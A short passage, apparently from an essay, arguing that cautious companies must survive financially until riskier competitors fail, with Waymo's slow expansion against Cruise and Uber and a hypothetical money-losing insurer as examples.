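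Careful companies also have to stay in business until their less careful competitors fail. Waymo could afford to expand slowly while Cruise and Uber took more risks, because Alphabet funded it through years of losses. A mid-sized insurer that loses $10 million a year to a faster competitor may not last until that competitor's first disaster.
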